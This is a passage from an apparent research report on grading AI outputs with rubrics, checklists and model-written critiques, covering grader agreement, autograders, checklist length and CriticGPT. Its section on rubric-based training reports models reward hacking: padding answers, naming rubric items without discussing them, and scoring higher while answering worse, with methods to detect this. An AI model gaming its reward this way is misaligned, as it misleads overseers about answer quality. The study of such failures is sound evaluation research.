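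Caps and required criteria make a grader's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric has five required criteria, and the grader judges each correctly 90% of the time and errors are independent, only 59% of flawless reports pass (0.9⁵). Rubrics should therefore have few required criteria, and a second person should check any verdict that would fail a report.

### Agreement between graders

In all three benchmarks, language models grade most of the answers. To check a model's grading, researchers compare its verdicts with those of experts, usually by a measure called macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the model's "met" verdicts that the expert shares, and recall is the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the model also gives. F1 combines them:

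F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose an expert marks 70 of 100 criteria as met and a careless grader marks all 100 as met. They agree on 70% of criteria, but F1 is 0.82 for "met" and zero for "not met", so macro F1 is only 0.41.

| | HealthBench | ResearchRubrics | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 101 | 1,100 |
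| Authors of the criteria | Physicians | Generalists with a science or engineering background | Lawyers and finance professionals |
| Criteria per request | Median 12 (sample) | 20 to 43 | 10 to 30 |
| Weights | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Macro F1, model and expert | 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1, two experts | 0.73 (sample) | Not given | 0.81 |

The median for HealthBench comes from the study of Google's summaries, and the figure of 0.71 comes from Sharma and colleagues. The figure for two physicians comes from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, and covers 52 of the original cases.

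In PRBench's comparison on 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.61 between the model and the experts, and 0.59 between experts. HealthBench's 60,896 physician verdicts cover only the 34 consensus criteria, so they don't show how well a model grades the criteria specific to one conversation, which make up most of the rubrics.

Two graders can agree on most single criteria and still give the same answer very different final scores. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, but their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average across 78 cases, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces such differences, unless one grader is consistently stricter, but it can't help a client who has a single report graded.

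*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looked for the causes of such differences. Its statistical model left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, even when it allowed each physician to interpret each criterion differently. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of that variation may come from physicians who would have given a different verdict on another day.

Allowing partial credit reduced agreement between models and people in ResearchRubrics. Macro F1 was 0.72–0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53–0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the drop would happen even without added ambiguity, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.33 with three.

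### RAND's comparison of automated graders

An evaluator who uses a model as a grader can give it the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), the American research organisation RAND compared these options and several others on four sets of material that experts had already scored. It measured the average difference between the model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of five models tested.

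| Material | Whole rubric at once | Rubric in parts | Rubric rewritten by a model | Automatically tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| 48 answers about biology | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| 70 attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

Giving GPT-4.1 the whole rubric produced the lowest error, or very close to it, each time. In the biology test, smaller models did better with one item at a time, perhaps because they had trouble applying as many as 22 items at once, but those differences could mostly be due to chance.

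These results seem to conflict with the finding that people scored summaries more consistently when they judged them clause by clause. But those raters divided up the text, whereas here the model received the whole text with one part of the rubric at a time. For the essays and the harmful requests, another model had also written the criteria, with weights fitted to artificial examples. The poor results may therefore come from bad criteria as much as from grading each criterion separately.

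Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology answers. The model's scores were closer to the experts' on the essays, and there was no significant difference on biology. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. With so few people, the comparison is weak evidence about non-experts in general, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The test measured only how closely a grader matched the experts' scores, not whether it identified the same weaknesses.

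### Rubrics written by models

People can spend 28 hours per request writing rubrics for a benchmark, but not for training a model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on about 32,000 medical and scientific requests, and writing rubrics for all of them at that rate would have taken some 900,000 hours. They instead used RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated by a largely automated process.

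The evidence on rubrics that models write or revise is mostly discouraging. Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their criteria with qualifications and examples. For yes-or-no verdicts, agreement between model graders and people, measured by macro F1, fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is not far above guessing. Short examples written by people, such as the name of a relevant law, had raised macro F1 by one to three points. Sharma and colleagues suspect the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

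In RAND's results, a more detailed version of the rubric, written by a model, made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 on essays and biology but more than quadrupled its error on the harmful requests. Dev and colleagues also had a person check the criteria and weights that a model had derived from the original rubrics. The person found nothing to correct, but GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests was still more than twice as high with these criteria as with the original rubric.

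This supports the decision by Sharma and colleagues to have people write the criteria from the start. They worried that reviewers who only check a model's list would be anchored by it and overlook missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead uses model-written rubrics, but finds and repairs their defects before training begins.

### Foreseen and unforeseen defects

Like the checklists used in formal inspection, rubrics replace a general impression with explicit questions. Inspectors base their checklists on records of past defects, and Han and colleagues similarly describe rubrics that researchers distil from a model's earlier failures.

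An inspector's list of questions has a different purpose, though. It helps the team find defects, and the recorder writes down any defect they find, whether or not a question led to it. A grader with a rubric is finished after judging every criterion. If the bus report relies on a fuel price from the wrong country and no criterion mentions fuel prices, the mistake doesn't change its score. A person might notice it anyway, but the form has nowhere to record it. A model that receives one criterion at a time isn't prompted to check for it.

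*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how often this happens in medicine. One model, o3, answered HealthBench's questions, and another model inserted an error into each answer. Graders then scored both versions with the original rubric. Equal scores almost always mean that the error changed no verdict, since changes cancelled out in only 1.2% of cases. The rubrics missed some of the inserted errors, even though physicians had written the rubrics carefully.

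One reason for blind spots is that rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains. Experts can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way it might be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from their training rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the grader to check whether a statement is true, or that something is absent, carried 8.6%. HealthBench was better balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

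An output can score well on a rubric and still have many defects, as the ResearchRubrics results show. Google's Gemini tool had the highest score, 68%, and Perplexity's had the lowest, 57%. According to Sharma and colleagues, Gemini produced 111 citations, of which 81% were accurate, and Perplexity produced 31, of which 90% were accurate. Gemini therefore had about 21 faulty citations and Perplexity about three. Gemini also had over three times as many correct citations, so the ranking may well be right, but someone who has to correct the report would want to know about the faulty ones.

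As with scenarios, the evaluator can supplement a rubric with a form for defects its criteria don't cover, then turn the ones that recur into criteria for the next round. The agreement figures for the three benchmarks don't show whether people find more defects with a rubric than without one. A rubric could remind them of likely faults, but they might also stop looking once they've filled it in, as they might with a scenario.

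### Models that learn the rubric

In reinforcement learning with a rubric, a model writes several answers to the same request, a judge model scores each one, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model favours whatever earns points, even if it doesn't make the answer better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes, mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric. In each of two subjects, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the training. The table covers the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check and shows the share that all three panel members rejected.

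| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. A better judge greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In 36% of the wrongly accepted cases, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. PRBench's rules forbid criteria that combine requirements in this way. In most of the other cases, the judge assumed something the answer had not stated or accepted a related topic instead of the required point.

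The panel then compared the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. Its members preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of requests when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost almost three for conciseness and nearly one for factual correctness. Its answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

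These comparisons are limited because the panel consisted of models, which may share blind spots, and because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. However, the panel's verdicts on single criteria matched experts' about as well as experts match each other.

### Criteria that cannot be traded

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that gaps in the rubrics led to the worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. When every criterion earns a fixed number of points, a model can make up for a wrong decision by adding material that easily earns points. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and still failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

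The incentive was visible even before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the score.

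ProRubric addresses this by grouping related criteria. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's positive criteria and has none of the faults the group lists. In the bus example, suppose the recommendation and the tunnel form one group worth 18 points, while the lifetime cost and the power connection are scored separately. The report recommends the wrong bus, so it loses all 18 points and scores 5/28, or 0.18. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a failure clause, such as one that awards the group no points if the answer delays urgent care.

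The table compares ways of training one small model, Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on its consensus criteria, which the training did not use.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary sum with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
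| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped. This casts some doubt on length penalties, such as the one OpenAI has introduced for HealthBench, as a remedy. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the loss, so summing the criteria accounts for part of the damage. But even ProRubric left the model 17 points below where it had started, with answers still over three times as long as the untrained model's. Gaps in the rubric could explain some of the remaining loss, as could the fact that the group scores are still summed.

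In medicine, having the judge read all the criteria and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, without any regrouping. This fits RAND's finding that a model graded best when given the whole rubric. In science, however, ProRubric did clearly better than the simpler changes. Training with the ordinary sum did not always do harm. For creative and practical writing, two judges who saw no rubric both strongly preferred the model trained this way.

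Other responses from 2026 change the training or monitor it more closely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the model can't settle on a fixed set of criteria. It also tracks how far the training judge's scores rise above those of a stronger judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model starts to exploit each one. They also test an automated agent that searches training logs for the point where the exploitation starts.

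Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to produce those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, the convergence stalled or reversed at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Developers can use this signal to decide when to stop training, but it depends on the same rubric, so they can't use it to find faults that the rubric omits. In both studies, judges who never saw the rubric exposed the decline, so evaluators of a model trained this way should have some of their raters work without a rubric.

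## Limits on the length of a checklist

The more criteria a rubric has, the less time a rater can give to each one. Software inspectors had the same problem with checklists, and the usual advice was to keep the list to one page.

### The one-page rule

Inspection textbooks such as Tom Gilb and Dorothy Graham's *Software Inspection* (1993) spread the rule limiting checklist length, and Bill Brykczynski included it in his 1999 survey of checklists. His reason, as summarised in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), is that people are less likely to read through a large number of items. That reason concerns whether inspectors use a list at all and doesn't establish how many more defects they find with a short one.

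A checklist's length in pages is only a rough measure of the work it takes, because a long list of simple questions can take less effort than a short list of hard ones. For example, the *Java Inspection Checklist* includes a question about whether all loops (sets of instructions that a program repeats) terminate. Answering it for a program with 30 loops requires 30 checks.

NASA requires the moderator to give each inspector a checklist or another aid but sets no maximum length for it. Under NASA's rules, the items should fit the inspector's perspective and cover the problems that matter most to the team. NASA suggests drawing them from approved checklists, records of past problems or expert judgment.

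### Whether checklists help at all

NASA justifies its requirement by claiming that teams can be a third less effective when their members have neither a checklist nor a clear focus. However, the studies it cites measured the effect of perspectives, and in one of them, the Bosch study, the checklist did worse.

Other evidence for checklists is mixed. In the experiments at Maryland and Lucent, teams using checklists found a smaller share of the defects in both documents than unguided teams did. Braz and colleagues mention two experiments with students in which checklists helped and others that found no significant difference. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections and found no evidence that a checklist made a difference. Cooper (2010), in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software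 Inspections*, surveyed 31 Australian software organisations and found that fewer than half used checklists in their reviews.

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether a checklist helps by reducing cognitive load, the amount of working memory a task uses. They hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Each developer reviewed three code changes. The first had 31 lines and three defects. Of the other two, one had 490 lines and nine defects, and the other had 233 lines and ten defects.

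One group worked without guidance. Another had an 18-item checklist beside the code, with at least one item relevant to every defect. The last group had a "guided" version of the same checklist, in which a tool highlighted one section of the program (a class or method) at a time, showed only the items that applied to it, and required the developer to tick them off before continuing. Developers with the guided version therefore saw fewer items at once, although the full list was just as long.

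For the short change, the guided checklist was associated with finding a higher share of the defects. For one of the long changes, which had 233 lines, the ordinary checklist was associated with finding more defects in less time. Wurzel Gonçalves told the research magazine Horizons that the guided version limits how people approach a complex task, while a simple list lets them find their own way through the code.

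That explanation is plausible, but the results only weakly support it. The study allows twelve comparisons (two lists, three changes and two measures of performance), so a few positive ones could be due to chance. Only 16 of the 70 developers were in the guided group. Most participants had little experience of code review, 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day, and all three groups found few defects. Developers who reported a higher cognitive load also did better. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that novices may have to make a mental effort to find any defects. If so, making a list easier to use won't necessarily help novices find more.

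### Seven items or 22

Braz and colleagues came closer to testing checklist length. They started with a 78-item security checklist from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, and cut it to 22 items for one group of developers and seven for another. Two other groups had no checklist, and one of these received only a general request to review the code.

All 150 developers reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which contained two security flaws. The code could write a user's unencrypted password to a log file, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

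| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with 7 items | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A single instruction to look for security problems raised the average detection rate from 12% to 54%. These percentages are based on the number of developers who found each flaw. Braz and colleagues describe developers with this focus as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds. Neither checklist improved detection significantly further.

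The seven-item list did better than the 22-item list on the weak protection, by 11 percentage points. With so few developers, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points in favour of the long list to 33 in favour of the short one. Any advantage for the short list could also have come from its relevance rather than its length, because all seven of its items were relevant to the code and some of the 22 were not.

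Braz and colleagues also knew which flaws the code contained when they wrote the lists, and both lists covered both flaws, so the seven-item list omitted nothing needed to find them. An evaluator who shortens a list before seeing the report may cut an item that would have caught a flaw. The results are also uncertain because 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment didn't finish it, and some may have left because of the checklist.

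The developers' comments help explain why the lists added so little. Some people who missed the weak protection didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and one had judged it a good choice. Asking whether the protection is strong enough can't help someone who believes that MD5 is safe. Finding the logged password depended more on attention. Developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find it, and several said the checklist had made them look at the code again.

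### Time per criterion

Suppose a rater has 60 minutes and has to search the report separately for each criterion. The table shows the time available per criterion. The first and fourth rows use example lengths, and the others use the lengths of real checklists.

| List | Number of items | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | 8 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench (median) | 12 | 5 |
| PRBench | 10 to 30 | 2 to 6 |
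| Long list | 25 | 2.4 |
| ResearchRubrics | 20 to 43 | 1.4 to 3 |
| OWASP's full checklist | 78 | 0.8 |

A long output leaves even less time for each criterion. Reading a 40-page report once at an ordinary speed takes 50 minutes. If the rater does that first, the remaining ten minutes of the hour allow 75 seconds for each of eight criteria or 24 seconds for each of 25. A rater can answer some criteria during the first reading, but eight are easier to keep in mind than 25.

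More time per item does not automatically mean more defects found. Suppose that when a criterion has a defect behind it, the chance of finding the defect in t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/5)

so the first minutes of a search are the most productive. The rater finds 38% of the defects with 25 criteria and 78% with eight. If every criterion had exactly one defect behind it, the long list would still be better, with 9.5 defects found against 6.2.

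The short list is better when the evaluator can predict where the defects are. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of a defect on each of the eight main criteria and a 5% chance on each of the other 17. The rater then finds an average of 3.1 defects per report with the short list and 1.8 with the long one. The long list becomes better only if the chance of a defect on each of the 17 minor criteria is about 25% or more. This comparison assumes that the rater divides the hour equally among the criteria. A rater who starts with the criteria most likely to reveal defects and spends longer on them would lose much less by using the long list.

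These figures are illustrative, and the benchmarks don't provide real ones for human raters. Their rubrics differ in length, but each request has its own rubric, so the task changes along with the length. RAND compared a whole rubric with its parts, but used models as graders. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator would have to have people rate the same outputs with long and short lists.

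### Ways to shorten a list

The simplest way to keep a checklist short is to drop items that rarely reveal a problem. Gay (2016), in a university lecture on inspections, recommends regularly adding new checks and removing obsolete ones. *Inspection Lessons Learned Questionnaire* (Wiegers, 2001) has teams discuss after an inspection whether anyone used the checklist and whether it helped them find defects. An evaluator can similarly record whether each criterion was used and whether it helped find problems.

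A checklist item's record is a poor guide to rare but serious defects. If raters using the item have found no defect in 50 reports, the defect could still occur in up to about 6% of reports. That rate may be acceptable for inconsistent abbreviations but not for a tenfold overdose. The evaluator should consider how much harm a missed defect would do as well as how often raters find one.

Merging checklist items often shortens the list without reducing the rater's work. "Are the figures correct, current and complete?" is one item but needs three searches, and a rater who finds the figures correct may tick the box without looking for missing ones. For a similar reason, PRBench has a rule that each criterion should test one thing. Merging does save time when a rater can answer the questions in the same place. For example, a rater who has found a price in a table can quickly check its currency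 and year.

Software can take over the mechanical items on a checklist. According to the University of Washington's *Inspection checklists*, programming languages with weaker type systems usually need longer lists. A type system is a set of rules about which kinds of data a program can combine. When the rules are strict, software catches mistakes that a reader would otherwise have to look for. NASA suggests that code should compile without errors before an inspection begins. For an AI-written report, a program can test whether links open, totals add up and required sections are present. But raters may take a passed check to mean more than it does, since a link can open a page that doesn't support the claim.

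Evaluators can also rotate items between outputs, for example by dividing 24 criteria into three sets of eight and using one set for each report. Over many reports, this shows how often a model makes each kind of mistake. Rotation is a bad method for a client with only one report, because by the formula above, a single rater finds 39% of the defects that the 24 criteria cover when using the whole list, but only 26% on average when using one set. Scores based on different sets are also not directly comparable. Evaluators can reduce these problems by keeping the most serious criteria in every set.

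### Dividing the items among raters

An evaluator with several raters can divide a long list so that each person gets a short one. NASA allows different inspectors to receive different aids. Suppose three raters have an hour each for 24 criteria. If all three use the whole list, each rater has 2.5 minutes per criterion. Giving each rater eight criteria raises that to 7.5 minutes, but only one person then checks each criterion.

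The total search time is the same, and so is the expected result if the three raters search independently. Two small changes can make one arrangement better than the other. In the second row of the table, a rater loses a minute on each criterion finding the right place in the report. In the third, no one loses that minute, but one of the three raters is careless and finds nothing.

| Situation | All three use the whole list | Each uses a third of it |
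|---|---|---|
| Three equally good raters | 78% | 78% |
| One minute lost per criterion | 59% | 73% |
| One careless rater | 63% | 52% |

Dividing a checklist among raters therefore suits criteria that require time-consuming preparation, such as recalculating a table or opening a series of sources. Division also helps when raters given the same list tend to find the same defects. However, each criterion then depends on one person. A rater who doesn't know that a method is unsafe will give the wrong answer, as some of the developers did, and no other rater will check it.

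An evaluator can give every rater the few most serious criteria and divide the rest by expertise. The time saved is limited because every rater still has to read the whole report.

### Defects that no question covers

Raters may stop looking for defects once they have completed a checklist, as they may with scenarios and rubrics, and a shorter checklist covers fewer defects. Cooper describes the general problem as one of balance, in which the benefit of pursuing one concern eventually becomes smaller than the risk of ignoring the others.

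Braz and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly instructions direct attention. One developer who had received no security instructions said they had focused on the code's structure and readability. Telling people to look for security problems presumably likewise draws their attention away from other things. The experiment couldn't measure that loss because the researchers had removed other problems from the code.

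The evaluator can also leave room for defects the checklist doesn't cover, for example with an open question at the end. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues similarly asked developers to note defects unrelated to the checklist, and NASA expects inspectors to think beyond their lists. An open question adds little work, but raters reach it when they are tired and have already filled in the rest of the form. Requiring an answer would prevent blanks but might lead raters who have found nothing to report false alarms.

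The evaluator can instead have raters read the whole report and record its defects before they see the checklist. In a trial of their material, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to read the code first, and each found both flaws. Some developers in the main experiment chose to use the checklist afterwards, as a second check. Reading first takes longer, but the rater's initial findings don't depend on what the evaluator thought to ask. The evaluator can also compare the two sets of findings to see which criteria add anything.

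An experiment on list length should measure this effect too. Raters could have one hour to check the same reports, which contain known defects, against either eight criteria or those eight plus 16 more. All the criteria should be relevant to the reports, so that differences in relevance don't affect the comparison. The experimenter would then count three groups of defects separately.

| Defects covered by | What the comparison shows |
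|---|---|
| Both lists | Whether more time per criterion helps |
| Only the long list | What the evaluator loses by cutting criteria |
| Neither list | Whether a longer list leaves less attention for everything else |

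## Critiques written by models for human raters

Raters with a checklist know what to look for, but they still have to find the defects. An evaluator can also give them a critique, which is a model-written list of possible flaws in the output. Raters then have to work out which flaws are real and what the model missed.

### From a list of alleged flaws to a decision

Suppose the city asks a model to criticise the 40-page report on electric buses. The critique might include this item:

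> Page 9 says the batteries last 12 years. The source cited there guarantees only eight.

The rater turns to page 9, opens the source, and accepts, corrects or rejects the item. After working through the list, the rater adds any defects the model missed, then scores the report or decides whether the city can use it.

The page number makes this item quick to check. An item such as "the financial analysis is weak" could take an hour, because the rater has to find the supposed weakness before judging whether it is real. Alleged omissions are also slow to check. To confirm that the report never mentions the power connection, the rater has to search all 40 pages.

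A model's critique can give a rater the list of problems that a second inspector would supply in a formal inspection. It doesn't replace the independent first reading that each inspector does during preparation. A rater who receives the critique at the start may look only at the parts of the output it mentions.

### Early results with summaries

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained a model to summarise one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting, and to criticise such summaries. The summaries were at most a paragraph long and covered passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words.

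The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including some with a deliberately hidden flaw. For each summary, one rater listed flaws without help, and another listed flaws with access to up to eight critiques from the model. The second rater could copy a critique with one click and then edit it. The table covers the deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers judged whether the reported flaws were valid. The last row is derived from the two rows above it.

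| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With the model-written critiques, raters found far more real flaws, and the share of reported flaws that were valid hardly changed. But the number of false alarms rose by about 70% because raters reported more flaws overall. They took only slightly longer with the critiques and edited just 15% of those they used.

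The critiques also lowered the scores. Without help, raters found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. An evaluator who compares two models therefore shouldn't give raters critiques for only one of them.

The benefit may be smaller for people who read the whole passage. Saunders and colleagues told raters to read only as much of it as they needed, so some unaided raters may have missed flaws that a full reading would have revealed.

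### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They also checked that an existing critique-writing model missed the bug at least once in three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and training made CriticGPT more likely to write the kind of critiques they rated highly.

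In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files from "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this security problem but exaggerated other issues in the same code.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on Python code with planted bugs and with natural bugs that a contractor had already caught. The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. In the joint condition, the review form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors rated the reviews without knowing who had written them.

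CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. For the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons and preferred joint reviews to the contractors' in 60%.

The joint reviews were more complete than those by contractors alone but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by removing bad comments. CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that didn't exist or complained about trivial matters. Joint reviews contained fewer such comments than CriticGPT's, though more than the contractors' own. Contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but added new ones less often.

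McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

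The critics did not significantly help contractors with difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that one attempt was too few for the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to write a correct program.

All of these tests used short code. Answers in the training data averaged under 400 tokens, and none of the code in the tests spanned multiple files. McAleese and colleagues point out that bugs in larger programs may be spread over many lines, which makes them harder to locate and explain.

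### More real flaws and more invented ones

Longer critiques are more likely to include any particular bug, but they also contain more invented ones. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of highlighted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training a model, because to find out they would have had to collect new data and train a model for each one.

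Suppose a report has 20 real defects. A rater working alone finds eight of them and raises no false alarms. A critic lists 20 items, of which 12 are real and eight are invented. If the rater accepts the whole list, recall (the share of real defects found) and precision (the share of reported defects that are real) are both 12/20, or 60%.

A more selective rater rejects half of the invented defects but also a sixth of the real ones. That leaves ten real defects and four invented ones, so precision rises to 10/14, or 71%, and recall falls to 10/20, or 50%.

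Either rater can also add defects that the critic missed. If the rater and the critic find defects independently, about five of the rater's eight will already be on the critic's list (8 × 12/20 = 4.8), so the rater would add about three.

| What the rater does | Real defects | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the critique | 8 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Accepts every item | 12 | 8 | 60% | 60% |
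| Accepts items selectively | 10 | 4 | 71% | 50% |
| Accepts every item and adds three | 15 | 8 | 65% | 75% |
| Accepts items selectively and adds three | 13 | 4 | 76% | 65% |

Selective acceptance removes four false alarms but also discards two real defects. This is worthwhile if missing a defect does less than twice as much harm as raising a false alarm. In a clinical summary, missing an overdose is far worse than making an unnecessary check, so the rater should need strong evidence to reject an item about a dose. By contrast, the three defects that the rater finds alone raise recall by 15 points without adding false alarms.

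Checking the 20 items on the list at five minutes each also takes an hour and 40 minutes, including 40 minutes on flaws that don't exist.

Invented flaws were still a practical problem in studies from 2025. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experienced developers assessed model-written reviews of ten pieces of Ericsson's code. They complained about wrong variable types, irrelevant or incorrect comments, and wordiness, even though the instructions had limited each review to 50 words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), Cihan asked two models whether 492 short pieces of AI-written code were correct. GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

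Model-written comments that a person accepts after checking can be as useful as comments from colleagues. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes a field study at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft, where developers used a reviewer based on GPT-4. The comments they accepted led to code changes as often as human comments did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't account for the time developers spent on comments they rejected.

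### Reward models trained on human critiques

Developers can try to make critics more reliable by training them on human-written critiques. A reward model judges another model's outputs during training, and a generative reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict. Developers often reward it only for choosing the same output as people did, so when there are two outputs, it can earn the reward by guessing correctly, even if its critique is wrong.

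Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach a correct verdict but give a flawed critique. This happened in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the models they tested. They used another model to check whether each critique made similar points to one written by a person. These figures may be too high, because a critique that named a real flaw the person had overlooked could count as flawed.

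In their training method, a correct verdict earns

1 + λ × s

where s is 1 if the main points of the critique are close enough to those of the human critique and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much this matters. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique. Two small models trained this way did better on held-out comparisons than the same models trained on verdicts alone.

Because human critiques are expensive, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, combined 12,000 comparisons that included one with 48,000 that had only a verdict. They trained one model to list the points that a good critique of a given comparison should make. It learned from lists that another model had drawn up from the human critiques, and it can then write lists for comparisons that have no human critique. A third model checks each new critique against the list. If the critique covers m points correctly,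 leaves out u and misstates e, it scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, leaves out one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on seven benchmarks that test how well a reward model judges responses.

The formula counts only points on the list. If the same critique also contained five invented flaws unrelated to those points, its score would still be 0.67. The benchmark results therefore don't show that raters would get critiques with fewer invented flaws. A critic trained to make the same points as human critiques may also miss the defects that people usually miss, because its training does little to encourage reporting them.

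### Human and model together, or the model alone

If a critic model finds more defects than a person, evaluators have to ask what the person adds. With CriticGPT, people mainly removed bad comments. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit at Google DeepMind from dividing the work differently.

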